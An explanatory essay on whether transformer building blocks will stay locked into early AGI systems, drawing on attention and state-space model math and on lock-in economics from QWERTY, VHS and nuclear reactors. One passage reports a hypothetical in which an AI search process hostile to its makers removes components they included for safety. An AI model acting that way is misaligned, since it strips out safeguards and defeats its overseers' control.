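# Architectural lock-in: whether the neural-network building blocks of early AGI systems will persist

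## What the lock-in claim says

Architectural lock-in is the hypothesis that the layer types inside the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will stay in use long afterwards, because people will have invested too much money and know-how in them by then for a change to be worth it. Engineers build large AI models by stacking a few kinds of layer many times. In most language models the main repeated layer is the transformer block, which a team at Google published in 2017. On the opposing view, the transformer block stays in use only because of its quality, and the field will drop it when somebody finds a better one, as it dropped recurrent networks for the transformer.

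### What a block does

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A block takes in one vector for every token and returns one vector of the same length for every token, so its output can serve as the next block's input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers and two stacks of six blocks, one to encode a sentence and one to produce its translation.

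Most of the work inside a block falls to two components. The token mixer moves information between positions; without it, the vector for a pronoun could never pick up anything from the noun the pronoun stands for. The feed-forward layer then processes each position on its own. In the 2017 design it multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it to 2,048 numbers, sets every negative number to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that narrows the result to 512 again. Around each component runs a residual connection, which means that the network adds the component's output to its input and passes on x + f(x) instead of f(x) alone. (A rescaling step, layer normalisation, follows in the 2017 block.)

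The residual connection matters for the lock-in debate because it makes the mixer replaceable. Each component only adds a correction to a running vector, so an engineer can swap one mixer for another with the same input and output shape and leave the rest of the design unchanged, though the network then needs training with the new mixer. *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision* (2021), a paper on image models, treats the block as a general frame with an open slot for the mixer, and a transformer as the version of that frame that uses attention.

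### Two ways to mix tokens

The transformer's own mixer is softmax attention. Three learned matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how well the two match. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for the position is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

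$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The division by its square root stops long keys from producing very large scores, at which the softmax hardly responds to training. In a model that writes text, a mask also sets the weights on later positions to zero.

Attention takes much more computation as texts get longer. The matrix $QK^{\top}$ has an entry for every pair of positions, so a text of n tokens takes on the order of n²·d operations per layer, where d is the length of a vector, and doubling the text quadruples that number. Vaswani and colleagues compared this with n·d² for a recurrent layer. Attention took fewer operations in their translation tasks because a sentence usually has far fewer than 512 tokens, and d was 512 in their base model. At 32,000 tokens, attention would take more operations than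 the recurrent layer.

Attention also requires a lot of memory. A model that writes one token at a time needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, and it stores them in the KV cache, which grows with each token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the cache's size for a model of about 7 billion parameters in *Olmo Hybrid*. For a 32,000-token text, one layer of ordinary multi-head attention needs 512 MiB. This falls to 128 MiB if several attention heads share their keys and values, and to 16 MiB if each position can also look back only 4,096 tokens.

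A recurrent mixer has no such store. It compresses everything so far into a state of fixed size and updates that state with each token. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, an essay from the research group behind the recurrent design Mamba, gives the equations that nearly all the modern versions share (SSM stands for state-space model, the family to which Mamba belongs):

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$$

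Here $x_t$ is the input at position t, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ what the new token adds to it, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. In Mamba, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the token, so the layer can keep information from some tokens and discard it from others. This design is called a selective state-space model. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence because each step had to wait for the previous one, which wasted parallel hardware during training. The newer designs avoid this problem by using a linear update, which lets a program regroup the steps and compute many at once.

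Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent mixer that Merrill and colleagues chose, shows in more detail what a state update can do. Its state is a matrix S, and each token changes it by

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

The last term of the update stores the value $v_t$ under the key $k_t$. The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, makes old contents fade. The bracket changes only what the state already holds under $k_t$. It erases that entry when $\beta_t$ is one half, and flips the entry's sign as $\beta_t$ approaches 1. In that limit, the bracket for the key (1, −1)/√2 is the matrix that swaps two coordinates. A layer needs this matrix to follow a program that swaps the values of two variables. The state of such a layer takes up 1.05 MiB, however long the text.

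Goomba Lab compares transformers to databases, which store every item for later lookup, and recurrent models to brains, which keep an imprecise summary of a long past. A recurrent model cannot read a phone book once and recite it. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while the fixed-size state of any recurrent model puts a hard limit on what it can copy. They also tested pretrained language models and found that transformers were far better at retrieving information from the context.

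Some recurrent networks are better than transformers at state tracking, which means applying a long series of changes in the right order, as when following the swapped cups in a shell game. Merrill and colleagues review proofs that no transformer of fixed depth can do this for inputs of every length, provided that two classes of computational problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ, as most complexity theorists believe. Gated DeltaNet with the sign flip can do it, but Mamba, which is also recurrent, cannot. A partly separate group, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), tested this in practice in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*. They rewrote the swapping problem as traces of running code, and the linear recurrent networks capable of state tracking learned it while transformers failed. When some of the changes were hidden, however, linear networks could do worse than older, non-linear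 recurrent networks.

On ordinary text the differences are small, though they point the same way. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares the token-by-token predictions of two closely matched 7-billion-parameter models, a transformer and a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid did better on most kinds of word. Its lead on nouns, verbs and other content words averaged 0.038 nats, which means it gave the right word about 4 per cent more probability. The lead nearly disappeared where a text repeated a long earlier phrase, and in an artificial test of closing open brackets, the transformer did better at every distance.

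### Leventov's three conjectures

When Mamba was new, the podcaster Nathan Labenz spoke of a "Transformer+" era, in which Mamba blocks would be used alongside transformer blocks, while some other observers saw Mamba as the transformer's successor. *AGI will be made of heterogeneous components* (Leventov, 2023), posted on the AI Alignment Forum in the last week of December 2023, draws three conjectures from Labenz's idea. It uses the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

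He conjectures that about five core types of block would be enough for such a system. They include the transformer, the selective state-space model and probably some kind of graph neural network, and he leaves the rest unspecified. The system he describes also has a few dozen classical algorithms that direct the networks, such as search and dynamic programming, and a dozen or two outside tools, such as a physics simulator and a theorem prover. He adds that a system meant to beat all of biology at its own tasks, including protein folding, would need far more variety.

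Leventov's next conjecture is the lock-in claim itself. Such a system would not be optimal, but its computing efficiency would probably be within a factor of ten of the best possible. By then, developers would have invested large sums in interpretability, monitoring, red-teaming and other research on the existing blocks, and they would benefit from reusing standard parts. Leventov expects these motives together to outweigh the remaining inefficiency and "lock in" the block types of the first AGI.

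His last conjecture is that the transformer block will very likely survive until the first AGI and beyond. One reason is again investment in optimised computation, adaptation to many tasks, know-how and interpretability. The other is a trade-off between working on the particulars of the present episode, where the transformer has the greatest capacity, and long-term memory, towards which selective state-space models lean. He argues that builders want a component that goes all the way to one end of this trade-off.

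The post gives no calculation behind either "five" or "an order of magnitude", and its argument depends heavily on the second figure. A challenger ten times as efficient would do the same work for a tenth of the computing bill, so keeping the old design would make sense only if switching cost more than nine-tenths of everything a developer still planned to spend. Much smaller gains were already attracting interest in 2023. The first commenter under the post said he was interested in Mamba because its training was about five times as efficient as the GPT-3 recipe. He also cited an experiment with Hyena, a convolutional mixer, in which a network of three-quarters Hyena and one-quarter transformer layers trained twice as efficiently as a pure transformer. If a twofold gain can draw researchers to a new design, a tenfold gain looks like a motive for replacing the old one. Leventov's conclusion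 is far easier to believe if the real gap is, say, 20 per cent.

### The overhaul view and the replies

Leventov believes many people in AI safety expect that a new block will one day beat all the current ones and that a "complete overhaul" of AI architecture will follow. His conjectures oppose this view. He notes that some who hold it expect the discovery to come during recursive self-improvement, when AI systems redesign themselves. He names no one who defends the view, and he explicitly warns that the one researcher he uses as an illustration may not hold it. He also doesn't argue for the view in his post, so the best case for it has to come from elsewhere, starting with the fact that the transformer itself became dominant through such an overhaul.

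One commenter came close to defending it. He expected AGI to become more capable and more efficient once it incorporated further insights from neuroscience, and he thought the resulting systems would differ fundamentally from today's. He also suspected, without giving an estimate, that they would need little computing power compared with current frontier models. If he is right about that, the lock-in conjecture is wrong, because existing blocks are much more than a factor of ten away from the optimum.

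Another commenter questioned whether the two views conflict, since automated search can look for good combinations of existing blocks and also find new blocks and add them "without phasing out the existing ones". On this view, a better block may take over only the work it does best and leave the rest to the existing block, which is roughly what happened to the transformer in the hybrid models that several large developers have since released. Leventov agreed but cautioned that a search process hostile to its makers could just as well remove blocks they had included for safety.

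The first commenter in the thread also disputed Leventov's claim that hybrids had generally been found to beat pure designs. The commenter objected that in the Mamba paper's own experiments, adding attention to Mamba helped very little, and that the large gains came from Hyena. Later work has favoured Leventov. According to Goomba Lab, dozens of research groups have independently found that language models predict text best with roughly three to ten recurrent layers for every attention layer, even ignoring the savings in computation. Goomba Lab works on recurrent models and has an interest in the result, but that interest gave it no obvious reason to concede that models should keep some attention layers.

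### Persistence through lock-in and persistence on merit

Leventov's two reasons for expecting the transformer block to last support different conclusions. Strictly speaking, lock-in means that developers keep using an incumbent although they would choose a challenger if both started afresh. The argument from investment supports lock-in in this sense. The argument from the trade-off is about merit. If attention really is the best available tool for exact recall from the context, developers would keep it even if switching took no money or effort, so its survival would not be lock-in.

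The two arguments also apply to different components. The merit argument, based on recall, is a reason to expect softmax attention to persist, but only in as many layers as recall requires, which may be few. It gives little reason to expect the rest of the block to persist. The investment argument applies to whatever the money went into, which may include parts with no special merit. A recurrent or other mixer that matched attention at copying from long texts would defeat only the merit argument, while cheap tools for rewriting software and retraining models would defeat only the investment argument.

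Counting the models that use an architecture cannot show whether it is locked in, because an architecture that is simply better could be just as common. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison in which the incumbent and a challenger get equal budgets and equal care, along with some measure of how much money and effort switching would take.

Even then, "starting afresh" is hard to define, because past investment can make a design better in the present. In the 2017 paper, Vaswani and colleagues chose between two established attention formulas, additive and dot-product, which had similar theoretical complexity. They chose dot-product because it ran much faster in practice, using matrix-multiplication code that others had already highly optimized, and they added the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ to correct its known weakness with high-dimensional keys. Judged by speed, they chose on merit, but that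 merit came in part from earlier investment in software. The designers of recurrent mixers now work under the same pressure. According to Goomba Lab, almost all of the new designs aim, among other things, to use accelerator chips efficiently, preferably through matrix multiplication. A fair test therefore has to specify whether the challenger runs on today's chips with newly written code or on chips designed for it from the start.

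### Four levels at which a design can persist

People who ask whether the transformer will last may mean different things. The narrowest reading is the exact block of 2017, with full softmax attention in every layer, normalisation after each residual sum, and position signals made of sine and cosine waves. A looser reading requires only softmax attention somewhere in the stack. A still looser one requires only the frame described in the MetaFormer paper, a residual stack whose mixer may be attention, something like it, or a recurrence. The broadest reading covers any deep network that learns by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its weights step by step to reduce its error.

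Olmo Hybrid shows how much the answer depends on how the lock-in claim is read. The Allen Institute for AI built this model from its own transformer, Olmo 3, by replacing the mixer in three of every four layers with Gated DeltaNet and keeping softmax attention in the fourth. Li and Merrill also examined a recurrent model with 1 billion parameters that uses Gated DeltaNet in every layer and has no attention.

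| Does this persist? | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid | Pure recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact 2017 block | No | No | No |
| Softmax attention somewhere in the stack | Yes | Yes | No |
| An attention-like or recurrent mixer in a residual stack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A deep network trained by gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By the strictest standard, the transformer is already gone, even though there was no radical change in design. Everyone who works on Olmo 3 considers it a transformer, but it encodes positions by a newer method and restricts attention in three-quarters of its layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. Vaswani and colleagues had proposed such a restriction as future work. By the two loosest standards, even the pure recurrent model counts as persistence, and replacing every attention layer might not seem like an overhaul to an engineer.

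The two sides disagree only on the remaining reading, that softmax attention will stay somewhere in the stack. This reading also best fits Leventov's claim, since he counts hybrids as support for it. But it is a coarse test, because Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid get identical answers in the table although three-quarters of their mixers differ. The share of attention layers therefore matters as well as their presence. Removing them all currently makes some predictions worse. Averaged over all tokens, the pure recurrent model predicted text about as well as a transformer of the same size, but where a text repeated a five-token phrase, it was 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse than the models with attention.

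The level also matters to the investment argument, because different investments depend on different things. Kernels for softmax attention, the low-level code that runs it on a chip, become useless once models have no softmax attention layers. Chips that multiply matrices remain useful if a recurrent mixer written to suit them replaces attention. Know-how about running very large training jobs might remain useful after almost any change except giving up gradient descent. People could also keep a block but change how they train it, since, as Leventov points out, a transformer need not learn by predicting the next token. Large spending on AI is therefore a reason to expect lock-in only at the level where a change would make that spending worthless.

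## Economic theory and earlier technologies

Economists have debated since the 1980s whether a market can adopt an inferior technology and keep using it. Their theory explains more precisely than Leventov's post how past adoption keeps an incumbent technology in use. It also helps to work out how much better a challenger must be to justify switching.

### Arthur's model of adoption

The best-known model of lock-in is in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). An earlier version appeared in his working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People choose between them one at a time, when their old machines wear out. Each person adopts whichever technology is worth more to them at that time and keeps it.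 Half of them, the R-adopters, initially prefer A, and the other half, the S-adopters, initially prefer B. They arrive in random order, with each arrival equally likely to be either type.

Each technology also gets better with use, because its users' experience goes into improved versions. If $n_A$ people have already chosen A and $n_B$ have chosen B, the payoffs to the next person are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
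|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-adopter | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $a_R$ is larger than $b_R$, and $b_S$ is larger than $a_S$. The positive numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adopter adds. An S-adopter gives up the natural preference for B once $a_S + s\,n_A$ exceeds $b_S + s\,n_B$, which is the same as

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

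Beyond this lead, everyone picks A. R-adopters already preferred it, and S-adopters now gain more from its popularity than they lose by giving up B's other advantages. Each new choice of A increases the lead, so nobody picks B again. Similarly, B wins permanently once its lead over A exceeds $(a_R - b_R)/r$.

Suppose that, before anyone has adopted either technology, A is worth 10 to an R-adopter and B is worth 8, while A is worth 7 to an S-adopter and B is worth 10. Each adopter of a technology adds 0.8 to its value for later adopters. S-adopters switch to A when its lead exceeds 3/0.8 = 3.75 adopters, so A needs a lead of four. R-adopters switch to B when its lead exceeds 2/0.8 = 2.5, so B needs a lead of three. If the first four adopters all happen to be R-adopters, everyone after them chooses A, because even the next S-adopter gets 7 + 4 × 0.8 = 10.2 from A and only 10 from B.

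A wins with probability 3/7, or about 43 per cent, which is the distance from the start to B's threshold divided by the distance between the two thresholds. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out the thresholds clearly but prints this formula with A and B exchanged. On average, the outcome is settled after only 12 adopters. B is the better choice for this population as a whole, because its basic value averages 9 across the two types, compared with 8.5 for A. The chance order of arrival therefore leads to the worse result in three markets out of seven, even though every adopter makes the best choice available at the time.

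A small subsidy cannot undo this. Once A leads by 50, an S-adopter gets 37 more from A than from B, and the difference keeps growing. Without increasing returns, early luck would have no lasting effect. If adoption did not change the payoffs, R-adopters would always choose A and S-adopters B, and the market would end up evenly split. Arthur found the same even split for technologies that get worse as more people adopt them, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out.

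He also described markets in which two technologies with increasing returns survive side by side. This can happen if the gains from adoption level off before either technology is far enough ahead. Different needs can also keep two technologies in use. Cotton mills used two kinds of spinning machine, the ring and the mule, until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked only with a narrow range of cotton grades, and mills differed in the cotton they could get.

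### Sunk costs and switching costs

Early adopters matter in Arthur's model because they leave behind a better technology, not because of the money they spent. That money is a sunk cost, meaning nobody can get it back, and a sensible buyer ignores it. Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion on kernels, monitoring tools and interpretability research for softmax attention. The choice to keep or replace attention should depend on what equivalent tools for the challenger would cost. This could be much less than $1 billion if part of the old work carries over, or more if the new block is harder to understand. The switching cost includes this new expense, retraining, delays and the risk of a failed model, but not the original $1 billion.

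Leventov's argument refers to "investments" without separating the total already invested from the part a developer would have to repeat to switch architectures. A large past investment is therefore weak evidence for lock-in until somebody estimates the size of that part.

Past spending gives the incumbent one advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a firm will keep using old equipment if running it costs less than buying and running something new. They are prominent critics of Arthur, but they accept this much as ordinary economics. Suppose a developer's chips cost four times as much to buy as to run over their lifetime. Once it owns the chips, it has only the running cost left to pay, which is a fifth of the total. A challenger that needs different chips would have to be more than five times as efficient before the developer should scrap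 working machines that it cannot sell or rent out. When those machines wear out, the developer has to buy chips for either block, and a challenger with a 25 per cent advantage comes out ahead unless the other switching costs are too high. Owning the old chips therefore delays a switch by a few years, but causes no delay if the challenger runs well on them.

### When a switch pays

A simple rule brings these costs together. Let C be the amount a developer expects to spend on computation from now on if it keeps the incumbent. Let g be the challenger's efficiency advantage, so that g = 2 means the same work with half the computation, and let K be the switching cost. With the challenger, the same work costs C/g. The saving is C − C/g, and a switch pays when

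$$C\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right) > K$$

The next table gives the saving for a small and a large developer. The spending levels are illustrations, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Future compute spending C | Saving at g = 1.25 | Saving at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $90 billion |

Each entry is also the largest switching cost worth paying. The developer's size matters more than the challenger's quality. A developer with $100 billion to spend gains more from a modest improvement than a developer with $1 billion gains from a very large one. Some parts of K also grow with size, because a company with more products has more to retest, but new kernels cost about the same to write whether they run on a thousand chips or a million.

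The rule leaves out several things. If computation becomes cheaper, a developer will probably do more of it, so the benefit of switching is higher than the saving on a fixed amount of work. Risk reduces the benefit. If the challenger has only an even chance of working at full scale, and the developer returns to the incumbent after paying K if it fails, the expected saving halves, and the $20 billion in the table becomes $10 billion.

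It is also easy to overstate g, because g measures the advantage across all of a model's computation and a new mixer may speed up only part of it. Suppose mixing tokens takes 30 per cent of a model's computation and a new mixer does that part with a tenth of the computation. The total falls from 100 units to 73, so g is only about 1.37. A mixer that also let the model learn more from each training token would reduce the rest of the computation.

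Leventov's step from "within an order of magnitude" of the optimum to lock-in looks weak given actual spending. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before. This money also pays for buildings, power equipment and ordinary cloud services, and nobody knows how much of it depends on the choice of block. But even if only a tenth did, an available challenger with g = 10 would save about $65 billion on one year's plans. It is hard to imagine kernels, safety tests and training recipes costing that much to replace. At g = 1.25 the saving would be $14.5 billion, which a serious risk of failure or a year's delay might cancel.

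The growth in spending weakens the investment argument further. Leventov expects investment in existing blocks to accumulate until a change is no longer worthwhile. That would happen only if switching costs grew faster than future computing bills. If C grows by 77 per cent in a year and K by 20 per cent, an existing block is easier to replace at the end of the year than at the start, even if its supporters have kept investing in it.

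A better defence of Leventov's conclusion is that developers can only switch to a design that exists, and nobody may know how to build the best possible one, which is what he compared the first AGI with. If the optimum is ten times better but the best known alternative is only 10 per cent better, the old blocks may well survive. This changes what the conclusion means, because the blocks would survive because of ignorance, which a discovery could end at any time. A tenfold gap would also justify a lot of searching. On the same assumption about spending, a 1 per cent chance of finding a tenfold improvement would be worth about $650 million.

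### The tuning gap

Lock-in is more plausible when a new design would be better once mature but is worse today. New designs usually start with slow code and settings borrowed from their predecessors. Somebody has to pay to improve both, and if the results are public, everybody else benefits without paying.

Suppose five developers each expect to spend $10 billion on computation. A challenger currently loses to the incumbent, but after $3 billion of tuning it would have g = 1.25. Each developer would then save $2 billion, for a total of $10 billion, so the tuning is well worth its cost to the group. But no single developer will pay $3 billion to save $2 billion, so the incumbent stays. More generally, if tuning costs T and N developers would each save s, the challenger can remain unadopted whenever T lies between s and Ns. Competition makes this worse, because rivals who get the same improvement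 for free can cut their prices and leave the developer that paid for the tuning with very little of its saving.

Arthur identified this problem in 1983. In his model, adopters pick the best version available, and no market exists through which later users could pay someone to explore a promising technology while it is still new. He considered patents as a remedy but found them awkward, because competitors can easily get around a patent on one narrow variant, while a patent on a whole technology stops others from exploring it. A government could pay for the exploration, but officials would then have to decide which technologies are promising.

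Liebowitz and Margolis think private owners often solve the problem. They compare a technology to a town whose location becomes more valuable as more firms move in. Nobody wants to be first, but someone who owns all the land can offer the first firms cheap leases and recover the money from later arrivals. The owner of the better location can afford a larger subsidy because that land will eventually be worth more. Similarly, a company that holds a patent or controls an essential component can pay to develop a technology and profit when others adopt it.

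Neural-network blocks fit this remedy only in part. Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer for anyone to use, and Merrill and colleagues did the same with the details of their hybrid, so neither design has an owner. But a company can keep its tuned settings and fastest code to itself, at least for a while, and a chip maker could recover the cost of tuning a block by selling the chips that run it best. A large developer could also pay for the tuning alone. In the example above, a developer with more than $15 billion of future compute spending would save over $3 billion, enough to cover the tuning even if every rival copied the result. The tuning gap is therefore least likely to stop the companies that spend the most on AI computation.

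It is much harder to say whether a particular technology lost because it was refined less. Arthur suspected that the steam car did. Buyers could choose among dozens of steam models around 1904, but petrol engines had taken the lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two versions were briefly better than the steam cars of the day. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol engines and improved them further. Arthur cited a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam car could be as light and fuel-efficient as a conventional one.

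Liebowitz and Margolis object that nobody can check whether a losing technology would have done better with more investment. They discuss electric cars, about which Arthur made such a claim in 1990. Batteries might be far better today if the industry had worked on them since 1900, but nobody knows what that research would have found. The objection also applies to the claim that a recurrent mixer would have won with as much investment as attention, which is part of what AI researchers call the hardware lottery. It has less force for neural networks than for cars because a laboratory can train two blocks from scratch with equal budgets in weeks, at least at small scale.

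### The QWERTY keyboard and the video recorder

Most discussions of lock-in start with the typewriter. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY keyboard in 1873 to stop the type bars from jamming. A Remington factory in New York then made about a thousand machines with this layout. Typists learned the layout because employers had bought the machines, and other manufacturers soon adopted it. August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in 1932, and hardly anybody switched to it, although Arthur repeated a report that it was 35 per cent faster.

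The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard famous among economists in 1985. He concluded, as quoted by Liebowitz and Margolis, that competition drove the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He accepted a claim that a typist who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard would recover the cost within ten days of starting. If this were true, the failure to switch would be surprising. David attributed it to a lack of coordination, because typists wouldn't learn a layout that few offices had, and offices wouldn't buy machines that few typists could use.

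The evidence for Dvorak's keyboard is much weaker than David's story requires. The Library of Congress (2023) describes a US Navy test with a reported 74 per cent gain in production, but Dvorak was by then a Navy commander and the Navy's efficiency expert on the matter. In 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, announced its own experiment and decided within months to stay with QWERTY. This decision counts against the coordination story in particular, because a buyer of that size could have ordered Dvorak machines and trained its own typists without waiting for anyone else.

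Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cited measured an advantage for Dvorak of between 2.3 and 6.2 per cent. Whether this amounts to "no evidence" is debatable, but under the switching rule an advantage this small might not justify retraining. At g = 1.05, a typist with 1,000 hours of typing left would save about 48 hours, so even a week and a half of full-time retraining would cancel the gain. At g = 1.74, the Navy's figure, the same typist would save about 425 hours. David and his critics disagreed mainly about the size of g, and the larger estimates came from the less reliable tests.

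Liebowitz and Margolis also thought that economists used the term "path dependence" for three different situations. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a country chooses which side of the road to drive on. In the second degree, people later regret the choice but couldn't have known better when they made it. In the third degree, people make the worse choice even though they knew, or could have known, that another was better and had a practical way of making it. Only this avoidable error shows that a market has failed, and the two economists found no convincing case of it. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their argument published in *Reason*, they complained that writers slide from the obvious claim that the past influences the future to the dramatic claim that it traps people in bad choices.

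Liebowitz and Margolis set a very strict standard for avoidable error. If arranging a switch would cost more than it is worth, they count the switch as impractical and the situation as efficient. That may be right for judging markets, but neural-network blocks can be locked in without anyone making a mistake. A developer that keeps softmax attention because the switching cost K exceeds the saving is choosing correctly, but its models are still locked in, since it would choose the challenger if it were starting afresh. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore give good reasons to doubt that developers would ignore a much better block, but almost no reason to doubt that they would ignore a slightly better one.

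The video recorder shows how quickly a market can abandon an early leader. Sony began selling its Betamax machine in April 1975, and the rival VHS format reached the United States in the summer of 1977. People who wanted to swap or rent tapes needed the same format as everyone else, so in Arthur's model the two-year lead should have helped Betamax a lot. But VHS overtook Betamax within months and by mid-1979 was outselling it by more than two to one. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

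VHS and Betamax were technically very similar, but VHS used a larger cassette and recorded for longer, two hours against one at first and then four against two. This mattered to buyers, who wanted to record whole films and football games. Each format also had a company behind it that expected to profit if it won and was willing to pay for partners and advertising. The case counts against the common story, repeated in the online appendix on Arthur's model, that VHS was the inferior format. It is weaker evidence about an incumbent that has been established for a decade, because few households owned any recorder in 1977.

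### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a closer match for AI than typewriters, because a few companies made very large investments under uncertainty. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. Engineers had several alternatives, including gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors. Robin Cowan applied Arthur's theory to this history in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 2009; first published in 1990). He wrote that people consider light water inferior to other technologies, and he attributed its dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development. The US Navy had chosen it for submarines, which gave it years of engineering work before electricity companies needed a reactor.

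Cowan's history closely fits the tuning gap. A customer that needed a compact reactor for submarines paid to develop one design, which then looked like the safest purchase for buyers building power stations, where compactness matters far less.

The pricing of the first commercial plants made things worse. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the two main American manufacturers offered early plants at a fixed price and lost heavily on them. The low prices led electricity companies to underestimate what a reactor cost, and many ordered further plants without a fixed price. Reliable figures for construction and operation arrived only after the industry had ordered most of today's plants.

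These losses complicate Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about owners. The manufacturers behaved much like the landowner in their example, selling cheaply to the first customers and hoping to recover the money later. But such subsidies help whichever design has a rich sponsor at the right moment, and in this case they spread a design before anyone had good evidence about its costs. An owner's willingness to subsidize a design is a sign of quality only if the owner understands the design well enough to judge it.

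Cowan's case does not prove that the market chose badly. The alternatives never had a comparable development programme, so nobody knows what they would have cost once mature. If buyers lacked reliable costs for light-water plants, they could hardly have compared them with anything else. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the choice of light water would be at most an error that people could recognise only afterwards. The case is a much stronger example of persistence, since the early choice has lasted for more than half a century.

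An electricity company that orders a reactor may have to live with it for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models every year or so and can choose a different block each time they train a new one from scratch. They can also test alternatives on small models before spending most of the money. The reactor case is therefore most relevant if the industry commits itself before test results are available, for instance by ordering several years' worth of chips designed for one mixer.

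### Which conditions carry over to AI

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies the idea of lock-in to AI. He argues that early choices, including the choice of architecture, will shape later systems, and compares them to the choice of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. He offers no figures or test for architectures in particular. The economic-history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway benefits from using the same gauge as its neighbours because trains can then run from one to another. Users of neural networks do not need to agree on building blocks in this way. They can send text to an AI service and get text back without knowing whether the model uses softmax attention, a recurrent mixer or both, and two companies can exchange messages through models built from entirely different blocks.

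This removes the main obstacle in the typewriter example. Switching to Dvorak's keyboard meant retraining every typist, whereas switching to a new block mostly burdens the company that trains the model. Its customers might notice only that the service has become cheaper or handles long documents differently. Compatibility still matters to people who download a model and run it themselves, because their software has to support its block, but they can often wait for a software update.

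David traced the persistence of QWERTY to three conditions: parts that have to fit one another, costs that fall with scale, and investments that are hard to reverse. All three exist in AI, though they apply mainly to suppliers. A block has to fit the chips and software that run it. Developers who use the same block share the cost of its kernels and find each other's bugs, so each additional user makes the block a little better for the rest. Arthur's model represents this effect with the parameters r and s. Specialised kernels and chips are hard to reuse, though chips for general matrix multiplication are not.

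Arthur's conclusion that one technology must drive out the other carries over less well. His adopters each choose A or B and cannot switch, whereas the designer of a hybrid model can use both, much as the cotton industry kept two kinds of spinning machine for different grades of cotton. Arthur also assumed a long sequence of small buyers, none of whom could deliberately affect the outcome. In AI, a handful of companies account for much of the spending. If one of them pays to develop a rival architecture and releases the code, it can remove much of the incumbent architecture's advantage for everyone else.

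## How earlier neural-network blocks were replaced

In 2017 Google's translation service ran on the LSTM, then the standard recurrent layer for language. That year Google published a rival block, the transformer. Google researchers later tried the transformer on images, where convolutional networks were standard. These two switches are the closest thing to natural experiments on architectural lock-in, because each older block already had fast code, working products and experienced users.

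### The LSTM before 2017

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM (long short-term memory) in 1997. Its layer keeps a vector of stored numbers, the cell $c$, and updates it with each token:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. They set, respectively, how much of the old cell to keep, how much of the new content $g_t$ to add, and how much of the result to pass on as the output $h_t$. The layer computes the gates and the new content from the current token and its previous output, $h_{t-1}$.

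This dependence on the previous output made training slow on parallel chips. Because the output comes from non-linear functions, a program cannot regroup the steps as it can in Mamba, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps. A transformer layer processes all 1,000 positions at once during training.

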